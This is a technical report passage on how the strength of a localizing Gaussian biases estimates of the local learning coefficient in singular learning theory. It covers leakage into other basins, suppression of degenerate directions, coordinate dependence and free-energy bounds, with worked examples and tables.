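For Δ = 0.01, R = 1 and t = 10⁴, the threshold for γ is 200. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 in difficult cases, partly because a large γ can overwhelm the signal from the loss. At the same t and R, γ = 10 excludes only basins whose loss is lower by less than 0.0005. At R = 10 this limit rises to 0.05, because the penalty grows with the square of the distance. The Gaussian therefore excludes distant solutions well, but not nearby ones with slightly lower loss.

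The Gaussian must be somewhat stronger than the threshold, because each stray sample contributes −tΔ to the estimate. In the example tΔ is 100, so if a share p = 1% of the samples stray, the estimate falls by about 1. Keeping the error below 0.1 requires p below 0.001, which adds log 1000, or about 7, to the required penalty γR²/2 and raises the threshold from 200 to about 214.

The bottom of the lower basin is not always the point that matters most. The sampler gains tΔ from lower loss and pays γR²/2 for distance, so the most dangerous point is the one with the largest drop in loss per squared distance. Hence w* remains the point of highest density only if

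γ ≥ 2t [L(w*) − L(w)] / |w − w*|² for every w.

In the earlier example L = w⁴(w − 1)(w − 2), the bottom of the lower basin is at w = 1.73, and its depth and distance from w* = 0 would give a threshold of 1.18t. The worst point is slightly closer to w*, at w = 1.64, and gives 1.24t. With a thousand data points, this raises the required strength from 171 to 179. The correction is small here, but it would be larger for a long slope that starts near w*.

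### The strength needed against an equally good, more degenerate point

If B has the same loss as w* and a smaller coefficient, then Δ = 0 and the log odds depend on the logarithm of t. The Gaussian shuts B out when

γ > 2(λ − λ′) log t / R².

The threshold grows slowly with t, doubling as t goes from 10³ to 10⁶. But the difference in coefficients, λ − λ′, can be large in a neural network. If it is 100, the threshold at R = 1 and t = 10³ is about 1,400.

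This kind of leakage may occur in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but starts to generalise only after much more training. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, interpret this as a move from memorising solutions to generalising ones, which fit the training data almost equally well but have a lower LLC. If they are right, an estimate at a memorising solution could leak into a generalising one with little change in the recorded loss.

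Noise in the training loss also affects these odds. Suppose that w* and a point in B make different predictions, and that the difference between their losses on a single data point has standard deviation s. By the earlier estimate, the noise shifts the log odds by about sβ√n in either direction. With a million data points, β = 1/log n and s = 0.1, this shift is about 7, while the logarithmic term is only 2.8 for λ − λ′ = 1/4. So which of two equally good basins dominates can depend on the particular data set, even when n is large. If the two parameters compute the same function, s is zero and this noise does not shift the odds.

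The thresholds also depend on how one writes the parameters. A smooth, invertible change of variables near w* can change the distance R, although Lau and colleagues prove that it does not change the LLC. For example, measuring every parameter in units twice as large halves all distances and makes the required γ four times as large, even though the network computes the same function. A value of γ that works for one network is therefore little guide to the value needed for another with differently scaled weights.

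### A worse basin can still take over at finite t

A basin with higher loss than w* has no effect in the limit, but it can matter at finite t if it is degenerate enough. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* describes this trade-off for the ordinary posterior. If two basins differ in loss by δ and in coefficient by λ − λ′, the worse but more degenerate one can hold most of the mass until the sample size reaches a critical value n*, where n*/log n* = (λ − λ′)/δ. Above n*, the better basin holds most of the mass. The paper also notes that changing the prior can delay or remove this switch, and a localizing Gaussian is a change of prior made for much the same purpose.

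In the localized posterior, t takes the place of n, and the penalty for distance works alongside the penalty for higher loss. The worse basin matters when

(λ − λ′) log t > tδ + γR²/2.

The left side grows with the logarithm of t, while tδ grows in proportion to t, so the danger is greatest at an intermediate value, t = (λ − λ′)/δ. The table gives an example with λ − λ′ = 10, δ = 0.001 and R = 1. Its last column shows λ′ + tδ, which would be the estimate if the samples ended up in the worse basin. All the values were calculated for this report.

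| t | γ needed to shut the worse basin out | Estimate if it is not shut out |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 136 | λ − 9 |
| 10,000 | 164 | λ |
| 100,000 | 30 | λ + 90 |
| 200,000 | none | not applicable |

The direction of the error depends on t. At small t, the other basin's greater degeneracy lowers the estimate. At large t, its higher loss raises the estimate, possibly by a lot. At an intermediate t, the two effects cancel and the estimate equals λ even though every sample is in the wrong basin, so a correct estimate does not prove that the sampling was local.

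The differences in coefficient can be large enough for this to matter. In the same paper's experiments, agents learned to find a goal in a grid, and the average estimates were 28 for an early, simple policy and 329 for the final, optimal one. With a difference of about 300, the term (λ − λ′) log t is about 2,070 at t = 1,000. The regret can't exceed 1 in this environment, so tδ is at most 1,000. By the leading terms alone, an estimate at the optimal policy with that t and no Gaussian would describe the region of the simple policy instead. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two numbers are themselves Gaussian-localized estimates and the constants omitted from the formula may be large for a deep network.

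### Raising t instead of γ

Cullen and colleagues advise increasing nβ before using any localization, since γ changes the distribution being sampled while a larger nβ concentrates the samples near the minimum. They warn that the sampler can cross into other basins if nβ is too small.

Whether raising t keeps the estimate local depends on the loss in the other basin. If that loss is higher than at w*, a large enough t removes the basin's contribution without any Gaussian. If it is equal, raising t makes the leakage slightly worse, because the required γ grows with log t. If it is lower, raising t makes the leakage much worse, because the required γ grows in proportion to t. A trained network is rarely at a global minimum, so raising t seems risky unless the run is too short to reach any lower basin.

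They estimated the LLC of one trained network repeatedly, changing only the localization strength γ and the SGLD step size. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude, with a log-linear relationship to γ. They attribute this to the larger volume of parameters that a less localized sampler can reach. Leakage could produce part of this trend, but so could the Gaussian's direct effect on samples near w*, and the step size adds its own errors. The experiment shows that estimates made with different settings aren't comparable, but it doesn't separate these causes.

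### The Gaussian calculation for K = x²y⁴

We can check the threshold for equally good points using the loss excess K = x²y⁴, because one of the two integrals has an exact solution. As before, w* = (0, a) with a > 0 has LLC 1/2, and the line y = 0, at distance a, has a smaller LLC of 1/4. The rest of this calculation is original to this report and assumes no sampling noise in the loss.

The localized posterior is proportional to

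exp( −t x²y⁴ − (γ/2) x² − (γ/2)(y − a)² ).

For a fixed y, this is a Gaussian in x with mean zero and variance 1/(2ty⁴ + γ). Integrating out x leaves a density in y proportional to

(2ty⁴ + γ)^(−1/2) exp( −(γ/2)(y − a)² ).

The average of tK at a fixed y is ty⁴ times the variance of x. The estimate is therefore the average of

ty⁴ / (2ty⁴ + γ)

over the density in y. This ratio is close to 1/2 where 2ty⁴ is much larger than γ, and falls to zero at y = 0.

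In the density of y, the exponential gives more weight to values near a, while the factor (2ty⁴ + γ)^(−1/2) gives more weight to values near zero, where the loss hardly constrains x. The region near zero has a width of about (γ/2t)^(1/4), and averaging the ratio over that region alone gives 1/4. The estimate therefore moves from 1/2 towards 1/4 as the probability mass moves from a to zero.

With λ − λ′ = 1/4 and R = a, the general formula gives a threshold of

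γ ≈ log t / (2a²).

For a = 1, this is about 3.5 at t = 10³ and 6.9 at t = 10⁶. The table shows the estimate itself for a = 1, computed by evaluating the integrals numerically.

| γ | t = 10³ | t = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

At γ = 1, the estimate is close to the coefficient of the whole plane, although the sampler is centred on a point whose LLC is twice as large. At γ = 20, it is close to the local value. The estimate rises gradually with γ, and the simple thresholds are too low. At the threshold of γ = 3.5 for t = 10³, the estimate is only 0.29, and at the threshold of γ = 6.9 for t = 10⁶, it is only 0.34.

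The constants explain the discrepancy. A closer approximation to the ratio of the masses near zero and near a is

1.48 a² (2tγ)^(1/4) exp(−γa²/2).

Setting this equal to 1 for a = 1 gives γ of about 5.4 at t = 10³ and 9.1 at t = 10⁶, so the simple formula is low by about 2 in both cases. It would be sensible to treat such a threshold as a minimum and use a γ at least two or three times as large.

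This example also shows that the limit may matter little in practice. With γ = 20 and a = 1, the estimate must eventually fall to 1/4 because γ is fixed. But the mass near zero only equals the mass near a when t reaches about 10¹⁵, which is more data than anyone will ever have. At any realistic t, the estimate describes w*. At γ = 5, the leakage is already severe at t = 10³.

The threshold rises quickly as w* approaches the more degenerate line. At a = 0.1, it is a hundred times higher, about 345 at t = 10³ and 690 at t = 10⁶. A Gaussian that strong may also suppress the variation around w* that the estimate is meant to measure.

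One method of removing bias can make the leakage harder to see. To remove the slow correction from the multiplicity, Cullen and colleagues suggest estimating at several temperatures, plotting the estimates against 1/log(nβ) and taking the intercept. The method is sound for a single region, but the intercept extrapolates to infinite t, where a fixed Gaussian no longer keeps the estimate local. The two columns of the table give intercepts of 0.24 for γ = 5 and 0.40 for γ = 10. The multiplicity at w* is 1, so there was no such correction to remove, and both intercepts are further from 1/2 than the estimates they came from.

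### Letting γ grow with t

The thresholds suggest what the conjecture's missing conditions could be. Suppose w* is a global minimum of an analytic loss on a compact space, there is no sampling noise, and γ = C log t for a constant C. Let r be the radius of a ball around w* whose learning coefficient is λ(w*); such a ball exists by Muta and Imaizumi's result. Let λ₀ be the global learning coefficient.

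Outside the ball, the Gaussian factor is at most t^(−Cr²/2), so this part of the integral is at most about t^(−λ₀ − Cr²/2). It is negligible next to t^(−λ(w*)) if

C > 2(λ(w*) − λ₀) / r².

Inside the ball, the Gaussian factor is at most 1, so the integral is at most about t^(−λ(w*)). In a smaller ball of radius s, the factor is at least t^(−Cs²/2), so the integral is at least about t^(−λ(w*) − Cs²/2). Since s can be as small as we like, the exponent must be λ(w*).

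So λ̃(w*) equals the LLC in this setting when γ grows like log t, with a constant that depends on the distance to more degenerate minima. This report's argument is about the free energy of a noiseless loss, with the Gaussian left unnormalized. A proof of the full conjecture would also have to control the noise in the training loss. Because nobody knows r or λ₀ for a real network, a user can't choose γ from this condition.

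A local minimum that is not global is harder to handle, because excluding a basin with loss lower by Δ requires γ of at least about 2tΔ/R², which grows in proportion to t. With γ = ct, the exponent in the localized posterior is −t[K + (c/2)|w − w*|²], and the bracketed function curves upward from w* in every direction, however degenerate K is. The free energy therefore has coefficient d/2, the value for a regular model. This is too high when K is degenerate, whereas the estimate is too low. For K = w⁴, the estimate tends to zero instead of 1/4, because the Gaussian confines w to a range of about 1/√t, where w⁴ is far below 1/t.

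When a lower basin exists elsewhere, no rule for increasing γ with t can recover the LLC of a degenerate local minimum in the limit. If the Gaussian is strong enough to keep the samples out of the lower basin, it still distorts the estimate as t grows, and if it is weaker, the samples eventually escape. The estimate at such a minimum can be close to λ(w*) only over a limited range of t, or because the sampler doesn't leave the local basin during the run.

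### When the estimate describes one basin

For a sampler that follows the localized posterior faithfully, the estimate describes the basin of w* if all of the following hold:

- For every point w with lower loss than w*, γ is comfortably above 2t[L(w*) − L(w)]/|w − w*|².
- For every equally good minimum with a smaller coefficient λ′, at distance R, γ is comfortably above 2(λ − λ′) log t / R².
- For every worse minimum with a smaller coefficient, the combined penalty tδ + γR²/2 is comfortably above (λ − λ′) log t.
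- On real data, these comparisons still hold when training losses replace population losses.
- γ is weak enough that the loss, and not the Gaussian, controls the spread of the samples in the directions where the loss varies.

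## How a strong Gaussian lowers the estimate

The leakage thresholds set a lower limit on γ. There is also an upper limit, because the estimate falls towards zero as the Gaussian pulls the samples onto w*. How quickly it falls as γ increases depends on the shape of the loss. The calculations below are original to this report unless the text cites a source. They ignore sampling noise and assume that the samples stay in the basin of w*.

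### Curved directions

Near a quadratic minimum, suitable coordinates give K = ½ Σ h_i u_i², where u_i is the displacement from w* in direction i and h_i is the curvature, an eigenvalue of the Hessian. The localized posterior is then proportional to

exp( −½ Σ (t h_i + γ) u_i² ),

so each u_i is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/(t h_i + γ). Multiplying each variance by t h_i/2 and adding up gives

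λ̂ = ½ Σ t h_i / (t h_i + γ).

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) derives the same result in matrix form. A direction contributes its full ½ to the estimate if t h_i is far above γ, ¼ if the two are equal, and almost nothing if t h_i is far below γ. The ratio γ/t therefore acts as a soft cutoff on curvature. With t = 10⁴ and γ = 100, the cutoff is 0.01. Three directions with curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0.0001 then contribute 0.495, 0.25 and 0.005. The estimate is their sum, 0.75, while the LLC is 1.5.

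This explains the low estimate for K = x²y⁴ at the point (0, 0.1). Excluding the more degenerate line there requires a γ of at least 345 at t = 10³. The curvature is only 0.0002, so t h is 0.2 and the estimate is below 0.001, against an LLC of 0.5. At t = 10⁶, with the required γ of 690, the estimate is still only about 0.12. Until t reaches about 4 × 10⁷, no γ can both exclude the line and keep the estimate at nine tenths of the true value at this point.

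### The effective number of parameters

Twice this sum is a familiar quantity in statistics. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, studied how to fit a curve through noisy data when a Gaussian prior holds the curve's parameters near zero. In each direction of parameter space, the data contribute some curvature, λ_a, and the prior contributes a constant, α. MacKay adds up λ_a/(λ_a + α) and calls the total the number of good parameter measurements. A direction counts as nearly 1 if the data determine it and as nearly 0 if the prior does. The sum matches the one above if λ_a is t h_i and α is the localization strength. (MacKay writes γ for the total itself, which invites confusion here.)

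The same sum is the effective number of parameters in ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on the squared weights. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) gives the sum for the Bayesian form of that model and shows that it can't exceed the number of data points times the number of outputs, however many parameters there are. For a linear model, each direction that the data determine more strongly than the Gaussian does adds half a unit to the estimate.

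Muta and Imaizumi point out that MacKay's quantity is at most the rank of the Hessian, which is at most 2λ(w*). So the quadratic formula cannot exceed the LLC. It can fall short because the Gaussian suppresses directions with small curvature, and because the Hessian gives no information about directions in which the loss rises only at fourth or higher order.

MacKay also writes the sum as the number of parameters minus α times the total posterior variance. That form extends beyond quadratic losses. Suppose that K is homogeneous of degree p around w*, meaning that doubling the displacement multiplies K by 2^p. One integration by parts gives

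λ̂ = ( d − γ × average of |w − w*|² ) / p,

where d is the number of parameters. For K = u^(2k) in one dimension, d/p is 1/(2k), the true LLC. The estimate is therefore always too low, by γ times the mean squared distance from w*, divided by p.

### Damping

The same γ appears in work on influence functions, which predict how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The classical formula requires the inverse of the Hessian H, which doesn't exist when some curvatures are zero, so practitioners often add a constant γ to every curvature and invert H + γI instead. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that this damping is equivalent to adding a penalty on squared distance from w*, the same penalty that localizes the posterior. They use the localized posterior to define a new influence function,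 whose first-order term is the damped classical one.

In that setting, damping is needed to get any answer. In LLC estimation it adds a bias, because the directions it damps are often the ones that distinguish a degenerate minimum from an ordinary one. Kreer and colleagues say that nobody has a rigorous way to choose β and γ, and that both are part of the definition of the distribution under study. I would likewise read LLC estimates as values at a stated t and γ.

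When γ is far above every t h_i, the quadratic formula reduces to

λ̂ ≈ t Tr(H) / (2γ),

where Tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures. Cai obtains this limit too. It is t times a well-known measure of flatness, the average rise in loss when Gaussian noise of variance 1/γ perturbs the parameters. Lau and colleagues discuss that measure and argue that a Gaussian is the wrong distribution for a singular model, whose posterior is far from Gaussian. With a strong enough localizing term, however, their own estimator samples from almost exactly that Gaussian.

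### A slope left over from training

These formulas assume that w* is a minimum. If training stopped early, the loss still has a slope g at w*. For a loss with slope g and no curvature, Cai finds that the estimate is −t²|g|²/γ. Adding this to the strong-Gaussian limit gives

λ̂ ≈ (t/γ) ( ½ Tr(H) − t|g|² ).

Even a small slope can matter. With t = 10⁴ and curvatures that add up to 100, a slope of length 0.07 cancels the curvature term, and a larger slope makes the estimate negative. Raising γ brings a negative estimate closer to zero without bringing it closer to the LLC, though the change may look like an improvement.

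### Flat directions of higher order

In a degenerate direction, K = u^(2k) with k above 1. Lengths that the loss controls are of order t^(−1/(2k)), so it helps to write u = t^(−1/(2k)) v. The density becomes

exp( −v^(2k) − ½ γ t^(−1/k) v² ).

The Gaussian's effect depends on γ and t only through the ratio γ/t^(1/k), and it is negligible only if this ratio is small. So γ must be much smaller than t for a quadratic direction, √t for a quartic one and t^(1/3) for a sixth-order one. If the loss has a coefficient, as in K = a u^(2k), the same conditions hold with a·t in place of t.

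Well above the limit, u is almost exactly Gaussian with variance 1/γ. The average of u^(2k) for such a variable gives

λ̂ ≈ (2k − 1)!! t / γ^k,

where (2k − 1)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2k − 1. A tenfold increase in γ then divides the contribution of a quadratic direction by 10 and that of a quartic direction by 100. The table gives the estimate at t = 10⁴, from numerical integration of the exact density.

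| γ | K = u² (LLC 0.5) | K = u⁴ (LLC 0.25) | K = u⁶ (LLC 0.167) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.249 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.242 | 0.144 |
| 100 | 0.498 | 0.180 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | 0.476 | 0.023 | 0.0001 |

At γ = 1,000, the estimate falls by 5% for the quadratic direction and by about 90% for the quartic one. (For the quartic, the approximate formula gives 0.03, a little above the exact 0.023.) A 10% drop requires a γ of about 2,200 for u², 32 for u⁴ and 7 for u⁶.

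Directions of order 3 seem to occur in trained networks. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) classifies degenerate directions by their order k and assigns each a coefficient of 1/(2k). It reports order 3, and so a coefficient of 1/6, in small squared-ReLU networks trained with two different optimisers. In the same paper, the usual sampler gave a negative estimate for a single unit classed as dead, and no calibration setting fixed this. That failure may have other causes, but when a single direction has a true value of 1/6, even a small underestimate can make the result negative.

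### Comparisons between minima

Many users of the LLC care more about which of two minima has the lower LLC than about its value. The Gaussian can distort this comparison because it removes the contributions of the most degenerate directions first, rather than lowering every estimate by the same proportion, which would preserve the ranking.

A strong Gaussian can reverse the order of two minima's estimates, even when both use the same γ. Suppose one minimum has ten quartic directions, another has four quadratic ones, and all other directions are completely flat. Their LLCs are 2.5 and 2. At t = 10⁴ and γ = 10, the estimates are 2.42 and 2.00, which is the right order. At γ = 100, the order is reversed, with estimates of 1.80 and 1.99. At γ = 1,000, they are 0.23 and 1.90.

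If two minima have the same number of directions that aren't flat, but one has quartic directions where the other has quadratic ones, the estimates are still in the right order but the gap between them is too large. The true ratio is 2, while the estimates at γ = 1,000 differ by a factor of 20. This may have affected the comparison of entropy-SGD with ordinary SGD. Lau and colleagues used γ = 100 and 60,000 training images for it, so t is about 5,450 at β = 1/log n. With these values, the estimate is still 0.50 for u² but only 0.16 for u⁴. If entropy-SGD finds minima with more high-order directions, the Gaussian made them look even more degenerate than they are, though the direction of the result would still be right.

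Curvature alone can also make the estimates differ. A set of 100 directions with curvature 1 and a set of 100 directions with curvature 0.01 each have an LLC of 50, but at t = 10⁴ and γ = 100, their estimates are 49.5 and 25, respectively. If the curvatures shrink during training while the LLC stays constant, the estimate falls, and a reader could mistake this for a change in degeneracy.

### How the effect looks in a trained network

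A network has many curvatures of very different sizes, so the estimate should decline gradually as γ rises over a wide range. If the curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with 1,000 in every factor of ten, each tenfold increase in γ lowers the estimate by about 500. If the number of curvatures above h falls as h^(−a), for some a between 0 and 1, the estimate is proportional to (t/γ)^a over the same range. The log-linear dependence on γ that Cullen and colleagues saw could therefore come from the Gaussian's direct effect, without any leakage.

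Cai's experiments on handwritten digits show a similar trend. Cai estimates λ with t² times the variance of the loss, instead of t times its average excess. Both quantities have the limit λ under the usual assumptions, but the variance can be computed without the loss at w*. Cai trained five small ReLU networks and subtracted the noise that comes from evaluating the loss on small batches. At the last checkpoint, the average estimate was 70 with the narrowest Gaussian. Doubling the Gaussian's standard deviation three times raised it to 228, then 564, then 894.

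The variance should be the more sensitive of the two. For a quadratic minimum it equals

½ Σ [ t h_i / (t h_i + γ) ]²,

so a direction that the Gaussian has half suppressed counts for a quarter of its true value instead of a half. But Cai kept the step size of the sampler fixed while changing the width, and warns that the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A wider Gaussian also lets the sampler reach more distant regions, and any slope left over from training adds to the variance. The trend fits the formula, but it isn't a clean test of it.

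Comparing the average and variance versions could still be a useful check. At a quadratic minimum, they agree only if every direction counts either fully or not at all. If the average gives a much larger estimate than the variance, γ probably falls within the range of curvatures that matter. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both versions miss any direction that the Gaussian has erased.

### Two valleys that cross

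In the cases so far, the effect of a fixed Gaussian fades like a power of t as t grows. When the multiplicity m exceeds 1, the effect fades much more slowly. The simplest case is the pair of crossing lines from earlier, K = x²y², with λ = 1/2 and m = 2. We centre the Gaussian on the crossing.

For a fixed x, the density in y is a Gaussian with precision 2tx² + γ. Integrating out y leaves a density in x proportional to

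(2tx² + γ)^(−1/2) exp( −γx²/2 ).

When |x| lies between about √(γ/t) and 1/√γ, this behaves like 1/|x|, so every doubling of |x| contains about the same probability. The number of doublings in this range grows with log(t/γ²). At each x in this range, the average of tK is close to ½. For smaller |x|, the Gaussian, rather than the loss, limits y, and the average of tK is close to zero. The total probability of samples with such small |x| shrinks only as 1/log(t/γ²), and they lower the estimate by a similar amount.

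Cai solves this case exactly. With z = γ²/(8t), the estimate is

½ + z [ 1 − B₁(z)/B₀(z) ],

where B₀ and B₁ are modified Bessel functions of the second kind. For large t/γ² this simplifies to

λ̂ ≈ ½ − 1 / ( log(t/γ²) + 2.2 ).

The values below come from the exact formula.

| γ | t = 10⁴ | t = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

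The estimate depends on γ and t only through t/γ², so if γ increases tenfold, t must increase a hundredfold to keep the estimate the same. Even a weak Gaussian causes a noticeable error. With γ = 1, multiplying t by 10,000 raises the estimate only from 0.41 to 0.45.

The effect of γ also fades more slowly as t grows for x²y² than for a single degenerate direction such as u⁴. At t = 10⁴, raising γ from 1 to 10 lowers the estimate by 0.06 for x²y² and by 0.007 for u⁴. At t = 10⁸, the same increase lowers it by 0.014 for x²y² and by less than 0.0001 for u⁴.

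The same holds for any m above 1. The integral that normalizes the localized posterior has the form

t^(−λ) [ A (log t)^(m−1) + B (log t)^(m−2) + … ].

A depends on the Gaussian only at the most singular points, while B also depends on how far the Gaussian lets the samples travel along the valleys that meet there. The estimate is therefore

λ − (m−1)/log t + (B/A)/(log t)² + smaller terms.

The width of the neighbourhood affects the estimate through B/A, which for x²y² equals 2.2 − 2 log γ. This effect shrinks only as 1/(log t)², so in practice the estimate always depends somewhat on the chosen γ.

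This also affects the extrapolation to infinite t that Cullen and colleagues recommend. The two columns of the table give intercepts of 0.49 for γ = 1 and 0.52 for γ = 10, both close to the true 0.5. With a strong Gaussian, γ = 100, the intercept is too high, at 0.64, because the points no longer lie near a straight line.

### The choice of coordinates

The Gaussian measures distance in the network's own parameters, and many sets of parameters describe the same function. Take a linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and one output. The incoming weights are b₁ and b₂, the outgoing weight is a, and the target is the first input. If the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the loss excess is

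K = ½ [ (ab₁ − 1)² + (ab₂)² ].

For any positive s, the point a = s, b₁ = 1/s, b₂ = 0 is a minimum. Changing s rescales the two layers, as described earlier for ReLU networks, so it leaves the function unchanged. The LLC is 1 at all of these points, because two combinations of weights affect the loss and the third direction is flat.

The curvatures, however, depend on s. They are s² + 1/s², s² and 0. At t = 10⁴ and γ = 100, the quadratic formula gives the following values.

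| s | Curvatures that aren't zero | Estimate | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.01 and 100 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 and 0.0001 | 0.50 | 1 |

When s is small, the output hardly responds to b₂, so only a large change in b₂ raises the loss. The Gaussian prevents changes that large, so one of the two directions no longer contributes to the estimate. In the coordinates of the s = 1 network, this is the same as replacing the round Gaussian with one that is wide for the outgoing weight and narrow for the incoming weights.

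The LLC itself doesn't have this problem, because a smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies small volumes by a factor between two positive constants. This changes the constant in the volume law but not the exponent. Lau and colleagues note that this argument holds only in the limit of small ε, since the volume does change at any fixed ε. The estimate uses a fixed t, so the argument doesn't apply to it. In the strong-Gaussian limit, the estimate is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, so rescaling can make it arbitrarily large for the same function, as long as that limit still applies. Hessian-based measures of flatness have long faced the same objection.

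Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on this symmetry by rescaling two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed constant up to statistical error. To make the sampling feasible, they used preconditioning, multiplying the steps in each layer by a constant set by hand.

With correctly matched noise, preconditioning changes how quickly the sampler moves in each direction but not its target distribution, so it can't remove the target's dependence on γ. As printed, Lau and colleagues' update doesn't rescale the noise, so it isn't clear which distribution it samples. The experiment shows that the estimate can be stable under rescaling in an easy case, which is all they claim. It doesn't show that a round Gaussian of fixed strength has the same effect on rescaled networks.

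Cai sets the Gaussian's width according to the overall size of the network's parameters. This corrects for multiplying all the weights by one number, but not for scaling one layer up and the next down. The example network has the same parameter norm at s = 0.1 and s = 10, so it would get the same γ at both, yet the estimates at γ = 100 are 0.75 and 1.00 respectively.

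## Whether a Gaussian can stand in for the ball

Restricting the distribution to a small enough ball makes the estimate approach the LLC as t grows, even at a local minimum that isn't global. Using a Gaussian instead doesn't guarantee this. Comparing the two distributions' normalizing integrals shows where they agree. Unless a source is named, the calculations below are this report's own and ignore sampling noise.

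### Bounds on the free energy

Let Z_γ be the integral of exp(−tK(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²) over a compact parameter space W. Let Z(B_r) be the integral of exp(−tK(w)) over the ball of radius r around w*, and Z(W) the same integral over all of W. Then for every r,

exp(−γr²/2) Z(B_r) ≤ Z_γ ≤ Z(B_r) + exp(−γr²/2) Z(W).

Inside the ball, the Gaussian factor is at least exp(−γr²/2), so the ball alone contributes at least the left-hand side to Z_γ. The right-hand side follows because the factor is at most 1 inside the ball and at most exp(−γr²/2) outside it. The proof uses no property of the loss, so the bounds also hold for the training loss on any data set.

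Taking negative logarithms turns these into bounds on the free energy. The Gaussian version exceeds the ball version by at most γr²/2. It can fall below by at most

log(1 + exp(−γr²/2) Z(W)/Z(B_r)),

which is negligible once γr²/2 is well above log(Z(W)/Z(B_r)). This condition is the leakage threshold in another form.

The bounds are loose when many directions are flat. With f flat directions, the samples typically lie about √(f/γ) from w*, so the ball needs at least that radius to contain them. The first bound then allows the free energies to differ by f/2, which could exceed the LLC in a large network.

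### Why the estimate needs more than a bound

The estimate is −t times the derivative of log Z_γ with respect to t, with γ held fixed. Two functions can stay close while their derivatives differ. For example, if log Z were −λ log t + a sin(log t), it would stay within a of −λ log t, but the estimate would keep swinging between λ − a and λ + a as t grows. The two-sided bounds alone don't rule out this behaviour, but Watanabe's expansion does for analytic losses with a fixed prior.

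The area under the estimate, plotted against log t from t₁ to t₂, is log Z_γ(t₁) − log Z_γ(t₂). With γ = 10, r = 1 and negligible leakage, the areas for the ball and the Gaussian differ by at most about 5. Over a thousandfold range of t, the two estimates therefore differ by at most about 0.7 on average, though the difference could be larger at any single t.

One could avoid the derivative by working with the free energy itself. Lau and colleagues define an idealized estimator that subtracts nL_n(w*) from the ball's free energy and divides by log n. The bounds apply to it directly, but the constant-order term in the free energy leaves an error that shrinks only as 1/log n. For d quadratic directions with curvature 0.01, a prior density of 1 and 10,000 data points, the idealized estimator gives only about 30% of the true value, d/2. Differentiating removes the constant, so the usual estimate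 is more accurate at realistic sample sizes, even though it is harder to bound.

### Letting γ grow slowly

Suppose w* is a global minimum of an analytic loss. The earlier choice γ = C log t depends on an unknown constant C. The choice γ = (log t)² needs no such constant, because it eventually exceeds C log t for every C. It also grows more slowly than any positive power of t, so it meets the condition γ ≪ t^(1/k) for flat directions of any order.

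The two-sided bounds determine the free energy's leading term in this case if each bound uses its own radius. For the upper bound, we fix r so that the ball's coefficient is λ(w*). The leakage term is then at most exp(−r²(log t)²/2) Z(W), which shrinks faster than any power of t. For the lower bound, we use the radius 1/log t, so the Gaussian factor is at least exp(−1/2). In Hironaka's coordinates, shrinking the ball at this rate changes its integral only by powers of log t. Both bounds therefore equal t^(−λ(w*)) up to powers of log t, so the coefficient of log t in the free energy is the LLC.

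The argument for the estimate is only heuristic. In flat directions, the Gaussian keeps the samples within about 1/log t of w*. The lengths set by the loss, such as t^(−1/4) for a quartic direction, shrink as powers of t, so they become much smaller than 1/log t as t grows. The Gaussian should therefore be almost constant over the lengths that determine the estimate. Neither Lau and colleagues nor *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* considers a γ that grows with t.

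The table gives the estimate for the earlier examples with γ = (log t)², which is 85, 191 and 339 in the three columns.

| Loss and centre | LLC | t = 10⁴ | t = 10⁶ | t = 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²y⁴ at (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| u⁴ at 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| u⁶ at 0 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| x²y² at the crossing | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

All four estimates converge to the LLC, but the last two are still well below it at t = 10⁸. A fixed γ of 1 would give better estimates for u⁴, u⁶ and x²y² at every t in the table, but a much worse one for x²y⁴.

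The (log t)² rule may also need a very large t to work. By the leading terms, it excludes an equally good point at distance R only when log t exceeds 2(λ − λ′)/R². At t = 10⁴ and R = 1, it excludes the point only if the coefficients differ by less than about 4.6. A difference of 100 would require t of about 10⁸⁷. I would treat this rule as an answer to the theoretical question of whether some γ works, not as a practical way to choose γ.

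### When another basin has lower loss

If some other basin is lower than w*, γ has to grow in proportion to t. With γ = ct, and c large enough to keep the samples near w*, the quadratic formula gives the limit exactly:

λ̂ → ½ Σ h_i / (h_i + c).

Directions flatter than quadratic contribute nothing, as in the earlier case of w⁴, and curved directions lose part of their contribution. To offset a basin that is lower by 0.01 at distance 1, c must be at least 0.02. A direction with curvature 1 then contributes 0.49 instead of 0.5, and one with curvature 0.01 contributes 0.17. Extrapolating to c = 0 doesn't help, because the formula then gives only half the rank of the Hessian.

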